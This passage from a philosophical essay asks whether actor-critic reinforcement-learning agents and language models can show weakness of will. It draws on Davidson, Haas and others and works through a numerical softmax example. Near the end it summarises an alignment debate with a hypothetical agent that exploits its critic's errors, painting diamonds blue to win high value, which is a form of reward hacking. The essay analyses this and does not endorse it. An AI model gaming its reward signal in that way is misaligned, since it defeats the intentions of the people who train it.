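The natural reply is that human judgment lies between the extremes. Michael Stocker, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that mood, energy and interest affect how a person's evaluations turn into motivation. Sam's judgment that he should stop drinking may not make him stop now, but it may make him pour smaller glasses or stop an hour earlier than he otherwise would. A judgment can therefore guide action even when the person acts against it.

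An engineer could build an artificial agent with the same structure. Suppose a softmax actor's preference for left is 4 higher than its preference for right. Before each choice, the agent adds k times the critic's Q-value for each action to the actor's preference for that action. The critic values left at 1 and right at 3, so this shifts the gap by 2k towards right.

| Weight on the critic (k) | Remaining gap | Probability of right |
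|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 towards left | 0.02 |
| 1 | 2 towards left | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4 towards right | 0.98 |

With k = 1, the critic influences every choice and raises the probability of going right about sixfold, but the agent still goes left 88 per cent of the time. Its evaluation compares the present options, exists when the agent acts and affects what it does, so the dilemma leaves out a possibility. Some existing methods work roughly like this. The test-time correction in OPEX, for example, may leave the action well short of the one the critic rates highest.

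Such an agent may still not be akratic when it goes left. Davidson's akratic person violates a principle of rationality, whereas the agent with k = 1 does what its rule prescribes. Someone who considers the agent akratic could reply that human psychology may also consist of fixed influences that add up to a decision. If so, the difference must lie in people's ability to notice a conflict, regret it, and prepare for the next one, for example by hiding the wine. An agent that only adds two numbers has no record that they conflicted.

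A more elaborate agent could keep a record of situations in which it acted against its critic's ratings and the ratings proved correct. If it detected a strong disagreement between its actor and critic, it might search longer before acting, and give the critic more weight if the record included similar situations. If it still took the lower-rated action, the case for calling it akratic would be stronger, though it would remain doubtful whether the evaluation was its own and the action intentional.

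Haas's theory offers a second middle position. In the toothbrushing example, the deliberative system doesn't control the action, but it would have done so if its expected accuracy had exceeded the habitual system's. It can therefore guide action in a way that a PPO agent's critic can't. An artificial agent with a planner, a habitual policy and an arbiter between them would be a better candidate for akrasia than a standard actor-critic agent, because either the planner or the policy could direct behaviour by itself, and the planner could keep rating one action higher while the policy carried out another.

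If the policy always overrides the planner, however, the agent may be closer to compulsion than to weakness of will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this difficulty for theories, such as Mele's, that explain akrasia by the strength of a desire. A person who watches herself do something that horrifies her may not be acting freely. Watson admits that his distinction between desires and values doesn't separate weakness from compulsion.

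### What counts as the agent

Whether the first condition is met depends on what counts as the agent. If the agent is only the actor, the critic is more like a coach. A tennis player who ignores her coach's advice may be making a mistake, but she doesn't act against her own judgment unless she agrees with him. If the agent includes both the actor and the critic, the disagreement is internal. Barto places the critic inside the animal, which supports this broader view of the agent.

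One way to decide whether the critic's evaluation is the agent's own is to consider what removing the critic would change. A trained CoinRun agent would behave exactly as before, but a DQN agent would have no way to choose actions. Removing the critic during training would affect the CoinRun agent too, because the actor's updates rely on the critic's estimates. By this test, which isn't taken from the literature, a critic can be part of the system that learns without being part of the system that acts.

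The longer timescale suggests another candidate, the whole learning system, including the procedure that updates the actor. A shortfall that training steadily reduces isn't weakness in this system, because the system is doing what its evaluation recommends, only slowly. A failure like the DDPG deadlock described earlier would last, but the actor there has no gradient to follow, so the failure looks more like the inability Hare describes than a free choice.

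Even within a wide boundary, not every division of an agent is the kind that akrasia requires. Davidson later suggested that explaining irrationality might require two "semi-autonomous departments of the mind". In a passage quoted in the notes to *An empirical solution to the puzzle of weakness of will*, he gives each department its own supporting structure of beliefs, expectations and desires. An actor that outputs probabilities and a critic that outputs a number have no such structure. Zina Ward similarly warns on the Brains Blog that an explanation based on dividing the mind is only as good as the divisions it relies on. The code clearly separates the actor from the critic, but that separation doesn't make each of them a source of reasons.

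Writers on AI alignment disagree about how far the actor takes on the critic's evaluations. One side argues that the critic's feedback shapes the actor without making it aim for high scores from the critic. On this view, the actor responds to features that preceded good feedback in training, such as signs that it was making progress on its task. If the agent never encountered counterfeiting money in training, the actor would have no particular tendency to seek it out, even if the critic would give it an enormous value.

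The other side replies that the critic's gradients carry much information about its errors. If a critic overvalues blue diamonds, the actor may learn to favour blueness in general, and a capable enough agent that finds blue paint might paint the diamonds with it. The two sides disagree about how faithfully training copies the critic's preferences into the actor. Neither claims that the actor must consult the critic.

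If the actor copies the critic's evaluation closely enough, deleting the critic wouldn't remove that evaluation from the agent. Measurements by Garcin and colleagues give this some support, because the actor's features contained information about state values even when the critic had a separate network. But the actor doesn't necessarily use that information as an evaluation. To make the case for an internal conflict, researchers would have to find an estimate inside the actor that compares its options, show that changing this estimate changes what the actor does, and find situations where the actor acts against it.

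Cases of acting against one's own evaluation are easier to look for in language models. Before it acts, a model can write that one answer is better than another, and that text becomes part of the input for everything it writes next. If the model then submitted the answer it had called worse, its evaluation would have compared the available options, been present at the time of the choice and been able to guide it. The conflict would be between two things the actor had written, and a critic discarded after training would have no part in it. It would still be unclear whether the written comparison expressed the model's own judgment or only repeated what a person would probably say, as in Hare's inverted-commas cases.
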